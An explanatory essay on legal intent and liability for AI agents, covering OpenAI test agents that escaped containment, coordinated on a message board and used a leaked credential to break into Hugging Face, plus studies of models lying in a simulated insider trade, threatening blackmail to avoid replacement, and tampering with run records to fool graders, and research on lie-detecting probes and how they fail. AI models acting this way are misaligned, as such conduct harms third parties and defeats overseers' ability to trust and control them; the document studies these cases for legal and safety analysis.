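The agents wrote about what they were doing, both in their private reasoning and on the message board. The law firm Steptoe quotes one agent that described an attack as "outside intended scope", wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded, "We should continue." During the attack on Hugging Face, another agent wrote that it was using a leaked credential against a third party. It called this "arguably unauthorized" and risky, then added, "Yet goal solution."

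If an employee had written the second note, it would be good evidence under the Justice Department's rule. The leaked credential and the unrelated company are the facts that made the access unauthorized. "Arguably" expresses some doubt about the conclusion, but a person who sees that risk and goes ahead is at least reckless.

The information also affected what some agents did. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Others refused to join, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". This is the kind of evidence that would persuade a jury that a person understood the situation. It makes it reasonable to say that these agents had something that worked like knowledge, though not that they were conscious of anything.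 (Whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal states is a separate question.)

Determining what "the model" knew is harder, because the agents were separate runs of a few models and each worked from the text in front of it. A refusal by one run shows that the model could recognize the problem, but not that every other run did. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents generally realized the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it.

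Some of the agents' behavior resembles hiding evidence, which jurors often take as a sign of guilt. At least 20 percent of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in altering the records of their own runs. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated grader, not a human. That suggests they knew they were cheating on a test, but not necessarily that they knew they were breaking into a company without permission.

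Such notes shouldn't be especially hard to get into court. Steptoe points out that federal rules on exchanging evidence before trial cover data "stored in any medium", so a company would have to hand over relevant notes. The usual objection to admitting an out-of-court statement is hearsay, but the federal rules define hearsay in terms of statements by a person, and courts generally don't apply it to a machine's automatic output. The party offering the notes would still have to show that they were relevant and genuine.

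Agents altered the recorded results of some commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts. These were small tests, and the agents didn't seem to be trying to change the record of their reasoning, so the notes may be more reliable than the logs of what the agents did. Selection is a bigger concern because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning they could publish. A court would need the full transcript around a note before deciding what the note meant.

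### The confession argument

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. But Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that even if an AI agent did something intentionally, its intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies."

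Ohm is right about what an employee would face. The company would probably be liable as well, because federal courts usually attribute an employee's crime to the company if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A company can still be liable when the employee disobeyed instructions, so the fact that an employee had called the act out of scope wouldn't by itself clear the company.

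But replacing the words assumes that the law should treat software as it treats an employee, which is the hardest question to settle. An employee is a person with a mental state, and courts already know how to attribute that mental state to the employer. The notes raise the same problem, because a court can treat an employee's statement about their work as the employer's own admission but would need a new rule to do that for software. Without one, the notes are closer to a machine log, which can prove what happened at Hugging Face but not what anyone at OpenAI knew.

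Even the comparison with an employee helps OpenAI in some ways. The agents were cheating on a test that OpenAI was running to find out what its models could do, so successful cheating would have spoiled the result. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Courts interpret "benefit" to the employer generously, but an employee who did these things might look more like someone acting against the company than for it.

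Attributing the agents' knowledge to the companies would also produce odd results. OpenAI's agents recognized that Hugging Face was a real third party. Anthropic's agents, where the prompt said that everything was simulated, could reasonably treat a real company as part of the exercise. If the models' beliefs counted as the companies', Anthropic would have the better defense because it had given its models false information. Developers could then protect themselves by telling every model that its environment was simulated.

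Gervais and Nay propose assigning intent to suit a law's purpose. That might be acceptable for deciding who pays Hugging Face's costs, but a company facing a criminal charge should have been able to tell in advance whose thoughts would count as its own.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered a related question about an AI shopping agent. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store, and sued under the CFAA when Comet users sent the Assistant there anyway. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred Perplexity from letting the Assistant into the store while the case continued.

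Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, overturned the order. The Assistant sends pictures of the user's browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Smith concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company, and Smith wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." He added that courts should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability, and that Amazon's reading might make ordinary shoppers criminals for using the Assistant.

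The ruling therefore didn't depend on what the Assistant intended. Perplexity had argued that any intent the Assistant had should count as the user's, but EFF, a digital-rights group that backed Perplexity, notes that questions about AI "intent" turned out to be irrelevant. The court also didn't decide whether Amazon's refusal made the access unauthorized.

Smith limited the decision to the CFAA, a similar California law and the facts before the court. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or under the CFAA if it had more control over the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that the result might differ for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly. Users may also have taken on some of the risk, since Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against them. In comments published with McCarthy in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on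 Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and thinks that at some undefined point the provider will become the one legally acting.

Perplexity won because someone else was using its tool, so the case does not protect OpenAI. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had built the agents, was running them on its own systems and had set their task, so there was no outside customer in the position of Perplexity's users. Calling the agents tools makes it easier to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, just as a burglar who uses a crowbar is the one who breaks in. But a tool has no intent, so prosecutors would need to find the intent in a person, and nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face the way Comet's users had asked the Assistant to go to Amazon.

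Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned only the temporary order, so the suit could continue.

### What earlier warnings change

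OpenAI's staff did not know about the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening, but they knew quite a lot about what the agents could do. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What staff had seen | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage still didn't understand the board's significance |
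| June 27 | Responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents, and found that they were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that someone or something had taken over an internal service | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | An alert led investigators to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

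By early July OpenAI had reason to know that its agents might get past their isolation again. A court that combined what different employees knew, as in *Bank of New England*, could also treat OpenAI as knowing that agents had reached the internet, were cooperating and had taken over an internal service. But even this combined knowledge wouldn't include the intrusion into Hugging Face, which hadn't happened yet, so these facts are better evidence of negligence or recklessness than of intent.

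OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have", which is much closer to admitting carelessness. OpenAI also had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that reviewing agents' logs was basic monitoring (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*).

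Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and not locking its cage, although he wasn't sure the models deserved the comparison. OpenAI did have containment in place. The stronger complaint is that staff had seen agents get past it in May and June, and that the company resumed testing two days after the July alert with a repair that lasted one day. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that removing safeguards is standard when testing how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI plainly meant to contain the agents. It concludes that the test lacks "the hallmarks of criminal recklessness". Both points are fair, but neither explains why the run continued after June 27.

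It should get harder for any developer to argue that it didn't know its models might break into other companies' computers. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company could say this, and that a repeat would be "at a minimum knowing". "Knowing" goes too far, because a developer that knows its model can do this is aware of a risk but isn't yet practically certain that it will happen again.

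A developer that launches enough agents can be nearly certain that at least one will break into an outside system, even if each is unlikely to. Suppose earlier tests showed that one agent in 10,000 does so, and that each agent acts independently. A developer that launches 20,000 more has about an 86 percent chance of at least one intrusion, and one that launches 100,000 can be practically certain of it. Even then, the intrusion wouldn't be the developer's "conscious objective", as intent under the CFAA requires, so launching more agents strengthens a negligence claim far more than a hacking charge.

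Anthropic disclosed its intrusions after OpenAI did, but it found them in the records of tests it had already run, so OpenAI's announcement couldn't have warned it. Companies can't claim the same lack of warning for later tests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) predicted within days that the next company would find it harder to plead ignorance. Agents also improvised a message board in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Steptoe reports that separate runs, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5, shared instructions through a public code repository.

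### Investigations and possible suits

Tucker reports that, as of September 24, the FBI hadn't publicly announced an investigation into any of these incidents. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested it would focus on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which would exclude OpenAI on the known facts. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a congressional investigation.

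In June, before the intrusions, President Trump had ordered prosecutors to give priority to hacking cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order can't remove the requirement of intentional access. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop in an article of October 2 that he wouldn't be looking at a CFAA charge under the current statute. Some of the experts it interviewed preferred action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, and others wanted new laws. (Proposals include an AI Agent Accountability Act.)

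Victims can sue under the CFAA, but only for losses caused by a violation, so they have the same difficulty proving intent as prosecutors do. A negligence claim would not require proof of intent and could rely directly on the warnings from May to July. Its main weakness is that courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the costs of investigating a breach and replacing passwords are mostly of that kind.

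Britain's law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic offense in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to obtain unauthorized access. The firm asks whether Parliament should make it a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can do this sort of damage. Under such a law, prosecutors could rely on what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June without having to prove that anyone wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

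## Testing for intention: a simulated insider trade

Investigators had to rely mostly on transcripts to work out what the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were trying to do, but researchers can also test an agent's aims directly. A well-known 2023 experiment concerns insider trading, the crime of trading shares on important information that the public doesn't have.

### The tip and the report

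Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play an investment manager under pressure to improve its results. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how GPT-4 received a tip from an insider, traded on it, and then avoided mentioning the tip when it reported the trade to its own manager. The prompt contained no instruction to lie. The researchers also varied the model's standing instructions, from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading, and this substantially changed how often GPT-4 traded on the tip.

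In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation with seven models that anyone can download. Each agent saw a public recommendation to hold the shares and a private tip about an imminent merger. It decided whether to trade, explained its decision to its manager, and then answered a direct question about what it had known. The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. None of the prompts told the agents to use the tip or hide it.

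Agents working alone traded on the tip in 35.4 percent of runs. In 31.0 percent of all runs, or about seven in eight of those with a trade, they also kept up a false story under questioning. For teams of three agents, the figures were 68.2 and 62.2 percent. One Llama model wrote in its private reasoning that it needed to "formulate a deceptive response", then told its manager that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity and the timing was lucky.

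These rates measure what the agents did, which isn't enough to establish why they did it. Shkolnikov imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade and another to decide whether to admit it. The program would trade and hide it a quarter of the time, though nothing in it aims to mislead anyone. A rate of seven in eight is too high for fair coins, but a loaded coin could produce it. A model might have learned only that people who write about trades cite market analysis, in which case it would write the same report to any reader.

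### Defining intention by reasons

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons, without mentioning consciousness. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob wouldn't light the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

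For the trading agent, the question becomes this: if compliance staff would stay uninformed whatever it wrote, would it still write the false report?

Ward and colleagues built on a formal definition from Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, co-written with Max Kleiman-Weiner. In simplified notation, an agent that does *a* intends to affect the outcomes *O* if

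EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* = *Oₐ*)

and no smaller selection of the outcomes in *O* satisfies the inequality.

- *a* is what the agent did, here writing the false report.
- *a′* is the best of the alternatives being compared, here writing a truthful report.
- *O* is a set of outcomes, such as whether compliance staff stay uninformed.
- *Oₐ* is how those outcomes turn out if the agent does *a*.
- EU is expected utility. To calculate it, multiply the value that the agent places on each possible result by the probability it gives that result, and add these up.

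The right-hand side is therefore what the alternative would be worth if it came with the outcomes of *a*.

Suppose the agent assigns a value of 10 to keeping compliance uninformed, because it can then keep the profit. It assigns a value of -1 to inventing a market analysis, and -2 to the bad trades colleagues will make because the analysis misleads them. Suppose also that all these effects are certain, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

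| What is guaranteed | False report | Truthful report | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 | 0 | False |
| Compliance stays uninformed | 7 | 10 | Truthful |
| Colleagues are misled | 7 | −2 | False |

If compliance is certain to stay uninformed, the agent has no reason to lie, so it intended to keep compliance uninformed. Misleading colleagues was a side effect, because the lie remains just as attractive when they are certain to be misled. Guaranteeing both outcomes also makes the truthful report better than the lie, by 8 to 7, but the test counts only the smallest set of outcomes that is enough to do this. That set excludes misleading colleagues, since guaranteeing that compliance stays uninformed is enough by itself.

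Sometimes the smallest set has more than one member. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and either death would be reason enough. If one death were guaranteed anyway, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so the test has to guarantee both.

The answer also depends on how the outcomes are described. Suppose a prosecutor treats "readers are misled" as a single outcome covering both compliance and colleagues. If that outcome were guaranteed, the truthful report would be the better choice, so misleading the colleagues counts as part of what the agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on the model in this way. In court, each side would presumably choose the description that helped its case.

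### Side effects that count in law

A defendant usually can't escape liability by saying that a harm was only a side effect. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) therefore separates direct intent, which means aiming at a result, from oblique intent, which covers side effects the agent was almost certain would follow. Oblique intent can be enough for murder in English law and would count as knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*. The trading agent directly intended to keep compliance uninformed. It also obliquely intended to mislead its colleagues if it was almost certain that they would believe the report.

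A low chance of success does not rule out oblique intent either. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) describes a plane's owner who plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance. The bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, so the passengers will probably survive. But Ashton also considers how likely the deaths are if the plan works, and because they are then almost certain, the owner obliquely intends them.

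Steps that are necessary to reach a goal count as directly intended. In an English case Ashton cites, a man who bribed a mayor because he wanted to expose corruption still intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, the agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how a grader worked would have directly intended to break into its servers, if they could intend anything. That would be true even if they had no interest in harming Hugging Face.

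Oblique intent may be easier to establish for an AI system because investigators need to know only what the agent expected to happen, not how much it valued each result. But they can't find this out reliably by asking the agent afterward. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model must secretly pick a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the model later says it picked 7, that doesn't show it had picked anything. Even if researchers remove all randomness before the final question, so that every run is identical up to that point, the model may give different numbers. A model's later account of what it foresaw could be invented in the same way.

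### Running the test on a machine

Ward and colleagues also define intention by behavior alone. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system then acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition matches the one based on the system's beliefs and values if the system always chooses the best action, however the researchers change the situation, and changes its action only when it gains by doing so.

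The behavioral test can correct a natural mistake about what an agent intends. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin that is normally at the far right of the level. The agent became good at this and seemed to be after the coin. But when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin hadn't been its reason for going there.

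Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept steering the conversation toward bananas when the user mentioned an apple.

The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once that result was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues also consider a more plausible explanation, that the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating.

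The insider-trading test has the same weakness. Telling the agent that nobody reads its reports would guarantee that compliance stays uninformed, but it might also make the agent suspect a test. To check for this, researchers could tell other agents that compliance already has a recording of the tip. Lying would again be pointless, this time because compliance already knew. If both messages made false reports rarer, but an equally odd message about something irrelevant did not, the best explanation for the original lies would be that the agent was trying to keep compliance uninformed.

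Shkolnikov suggests a further comparison, between falsely denying a trade and falsely confessing to one. Only the denial protects a profit, so a model that makes both mistakes equally often is probably just unreliable. He also recommends looking at which answer the model scores higher before it picks one at random, because a model that favors the truth will sometimes produce a lie by chance. In his own guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of models, some deceptive-looking behavior didn't come from the mechanism researchers might have assumed. But in other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favored the deceptive answer. That is close to the question about compliance staff, and is better evidence of intention than a high rate of lying. (Researchers have also used probes to look for deception in models' internal activity during the insider-trading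 simulation.)

### The same conflict in different forms

A model's answer may also depend on how researchers pose the choice. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harmful actions to create 252 conflicts. In one, the model could avoid permanent replacement only by threatening to reveal someone's affair. They posed the conflicts in eight ways and used 94 of the conflicts in the six fictional settings below.

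| What the model had to do | Harmful choices |
| --- | --- |
| Choose between two labeled options | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Issue a command to a software tool | 73.8% |
| Act in a mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Act in a mailbox, with the facts given but the harmful option left to infer | 25.4% |
| Find the facts in the mailbox and infer the harmful option | 2.8% |

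The last figure, 2.8 percent, could reflect limited ability more than restraint. In 84 percent of those runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. When it did reach a decision, it chose the harmful action roughly one time in six, and a more capable model might reach a decision more often.

The increase from 47.8 to 73.8 percent is a bigger problem for inferring intentions from behavior, because the scenario was the same and only the form of the answer changed. A court shouldn't treat the rate from one test as the probability that a differently configured agent intended a harm. It would be better to start from the transcript of the incident and change one detail at a time.

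The model's choices still followed a pattern. In a simpler format, Jaipersaud and Creager had the model compare goals with each other and harms with each other. Those comparisons alone predicted more than half of the variation in how strongly it favored harm in held-back conflicts between a goal and a harm. It leaned toward harm when the goal was more important and toward refusal when the harm was more severe. Formal definitions of intention assume that an agent weighs outcomes in roughly this way, so the finding gives some support for applying them to language models.

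### Scoring a whole system

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure "functional intentionality", by which they mean how far a system behaves like something with intentions, whether or not it is conscious. Evaluators would give it 0 to 4 points on each of five qualities:

- purpose, meaning a stable objective;
- foresight about consequences;
- volition, meaning that it starts things without being told to;
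- commitment to a plan over time, including after interruptions;
- coherence between its steps and its goal.

The average places the system at one of five levels. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which puts it at the second-highest level. Its users might then require a lawyer to approve important clauses, or its developer might limit its memory.

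This could help a company decide how much supervision a system needs, but it is a poor test of whether the system intended a particular harm. Averaging also hides what matters most in law. A system with zero for foresight and full marks for everything else would score 3.2, higher than the contract assistant, although it couldn't anticipate any consequence of its actions. Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has validated the score, that the cutoffs are provisional, and that a system might imitate the relevant behavior during a test. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for individual incidents, which investigators would calculate after an autonomous system causes harm.

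### Scripts and imitation

Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied GPT-4's role and objective, so the insider-trading experiment shows that a model can continue a story about a dishonest trader, but not that it came up with a deceptive objective on its own. He compares the model to a person reading out a misleading script that someone else wrote.

Shkolnikov is right about where the objective came from, but intention doesn't normally depend on that. A human trader who lies to keep a profit still intends to deceive, even if his boss demanded profits. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows for an objective set by someone else. The origin of the objective matters more when dividing responsibility among people, since a company that told its agent to be ruthless is in a worse position than one that told it to be ethical.

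A more serious problem is that the model may be role-playing. An actor who lies on stage isn't trying to deceive anyone, and a model that treats the manager as a fictional character may not be either. The question about compliance staff can't settle this, because a good actor would also stop lying once the character had no reason to lie. There is a similar doubt about Anthropic's agents, which broke into real companies' computers after being told that everything was simulated. In a real brokerage, the false report would mislead the manager whether or not the model was playing a part.

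Even when a model is not role-playing, it may act as if it intends something without intending it. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warns against describing language models with words such as "knows" and "intends", which invite people to imagine a human mind. Ward and colleagues reply that a testable definition makes the word precise. But they admit that their behavioral test could attribute intent to a very broad range of adaptive systems. A thermostat seems to pass, for example, because it switches off the heating once the room is warm.

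Ashton argues that intent doesn't require a human brain, and points to companies and to crows that bend wire into hooks to reach food. That is a good reason to use the word "intent" to distinguish an agent's aims from its accidents, but a weaker reason to punish the agent, because none of these tests detects the awareness that criminal law usually requires.

The tests could still affect a human's liability. Ashton suggests that a general definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know what their systems were aiming at. If a brokerage's own tests showed that its agent lied only when the lie would keep compliance uninformed, the brokerage would at least have reason to know that the agent might deceive compliance again.

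## Reading a model's internal states: probes and self-reports

Researchers can learn the purpose of a trading agent's lies by changing what the agent expects. A court may also want to know whether the model had the truth available when it wrote a false statement. Researchers investigate this by reading the model's internal activity or by asking the model. Neither method is reliable enough yet to settle a disputed case by itself.

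### Building a probe

As a model processes text, it calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers, the successive stages of the computation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from these activations, such as whether the model is lying. Building a probe takes five steps.

1. Collect labeled examples. In a case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and got wrong a question that it otherwise answers correctly. Without that last condition, the probe might learn to detect ignorance.
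2. Record the model's activations for each reply.
3. Fit a direction, meaning a set of weights that separates the lies from the honest replies.
4. Choose a threshold, such as the score that only 1 percent of honest replies exceed.
5. Test the probe on kinds of lie that weren't in the training examples.

The usual formula, which appears in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), is

P(lie) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

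- *h* is the list of activations.
- *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation.
- *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
- *b* is a constant.
- σ turns the total *s* into a number between 0 and 1, using 1/(1 + e^−*s*).

A simpler method skips the fitting and sets *w* to the average activations for lies minus the average for honest replies. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (1, 2) for honest replies and (3, 1) for lies. Subtracting gives *w* = (2, −1). The average honest reply scores 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, and the average lie scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A new reply with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4. The probe flags it if the threshold is 3, a score that only 1 percent of honest replies exceed.

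### How well probes detect lies

Much of the later research builds on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a model short factual statements, with instructions to be either honest or dishonest, and trained the probe on the difference in the model's activations. They trained a second version on stories in which a character had a reason to lie. Their tests included role-playing and the insider-trading simulation. They averaged the probe's score over each reply and set the threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary chatbot answers. They reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of the lies at that threshold.

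In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. The released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of the average score for each answer. Correcting the threshold lowered detection on the role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 percent. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary answers.

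The probe did much worse on models that had learned to lie during training. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form of "went", but when asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. Across a set of such models, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.85 when a prompt told the same underlying models to lie. A new probe, which reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 on the prompted models to 0.65 on the trained ones.

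Another AI system that read the models' written reasoning did best, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favored this system. They had little choice, because testing a lie detector requires lies already identified by other means, so the test excludes any lie that left no other evidence.

The strongest follow-up so far is from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They look for "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that the model believes are false, and don't try to detect an intent to deceive. To decide what a model believes, they accept any of three kinds of evidence:

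- the conversation contains clear proof of the fact;
- the model gives a different answer once the pressure to lie is gone;
- the model's training could have succeeded only if it had absorbed the fact.

They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the falsehood is mostly evident from the conversation. Typically, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The larger probes also read six layers and many tokens at once, whereas the 2025 probe read a single layer.

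These probes distinguished lies from honest answers in most of eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, including seven from Cooney's team. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

In the strongest test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, a reader could not have told from the transcripts which denial was false. The probe caught 94 percent of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the true ones.

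The probe's failures are harder to interpret. One model promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers, denied doing so, and behaved normally with users of the free version. The probe flagged 94 percent of its false denials to business customers but only 2 percent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that when the model talks to free users, it may not "believe" it has the goal of promoting the company. They offer a similar explanation for the probe's score of 0.63 on the model that had learned to underperform at mathematics. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of this behavior.

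That explanation is plausible, and the researchers checked it with a second method of reading activations. But it makes the probe's errors hard to prove, since anyone could explain a missed lie by saying that the model was sincere. A lawyer defending the developer could make the same argument about a real incident.

### When information counts as a belief

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses, so finding it doesn't mean the model knew it. Similarly, an investigator could work out from an office's electricity readings which nights the staff worked late, even if the managers didn't know. A probe meant to detect lying can instead detect something else that happens to accompany lying.

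Probes often make the second kind of mistake. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. Eight of the nine earlier probe versions they tested on Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chance, because they were largely tracking whether the model had obeyed instructions. The ninth did well on this test, but its scores tended to be reversed on others.

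Role-play caused further problems. The researchers had models answer in character as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. One version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.86 when the honest answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. When both kinds of answer followed the same character instructions, the AUROC fell to 0.44, worse than guessing. The probe had apparently relied on the difference between the instructions.

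Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe to avoid these mistakes, and it scored 0.976 on the role-play test. This is encouraging, but they designed its training around the problems they knew about. On a newer model, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all their tests for known confusions but only 0.17 on role-play, so other confusions probably remain.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is like a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to the agent that deleted a customer's records, assuming a probe that reads whether the model treats "this folder holds a customer's records" as true.

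| Criterion | What it requires | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The reading is usually right where the model should know the answer | The probe reads "true" after the agent has opened the folder and seen the records |
| Coherence | The reading respects logic and survives rephrasing | It reads "false" for "this folder holds no customer's records" |
| Uniformity | The same method works across subjects | It also works for statements about passwords or geography |
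| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to do | Switching the state to "false" makes the agent readier to empty the folder |

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because the true sentences in a typical test are almost the same as the widely believed ones. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took a probe that was more than 80 percent accurate on common facts and added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. Coherence doesn't show that a probe tracks truth either, since the things most people believe can also be fairly consistent.

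Uniformity, meaning that a model represents truth the same way across subjects, is mainly a practical requirement. A model that represented truth one way for cities and another for arithmetic would still be tracking truth. In court, a lack of uniformity would therefore cast more doubt on the expert's probe than on the claim that the model knew something.

Evidence that a model uses a representation to make decisions is the closest to what a court needs, and investigators can test for such use by changing the representation directly. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model switches to the newspaper, the representation was probably guiding the choice. A large enough change to the activations can also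 break the model, so researchers should compare the result with that of an equally disruptive change in a random direction.

A state could meet all four criteria without showing why the model said something false. Shkolnikov's causal framework, published in September 2026, requires separate evidence that the model knows the truth, that it prefers the false answer, and that it prefers that answer because it will mislead someone. In his stock-trading experiments, two models favored concealment more strongly when the manager didn't already know about the inside tip, by 33 and 13 percentage points.

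The size of this effect depended heavily on how he worded the question. With positive wording the differences were 59 and 25 points, and with negative wording they were 8 and 1. Telling the models to maximize returns also made them conceal more even when concealment would lose money, so they weren't simply pursuing the goal they had been given. (He treats that comparison as exploratory.)

### Asking the model

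Asking a model what it knew is much easier than using a probe, but models learn from a great deal of human writing about thoughts and feelings and can imitate it without examining their own internal states.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) put known concepts into models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed anything. To isolate a concept such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated question.

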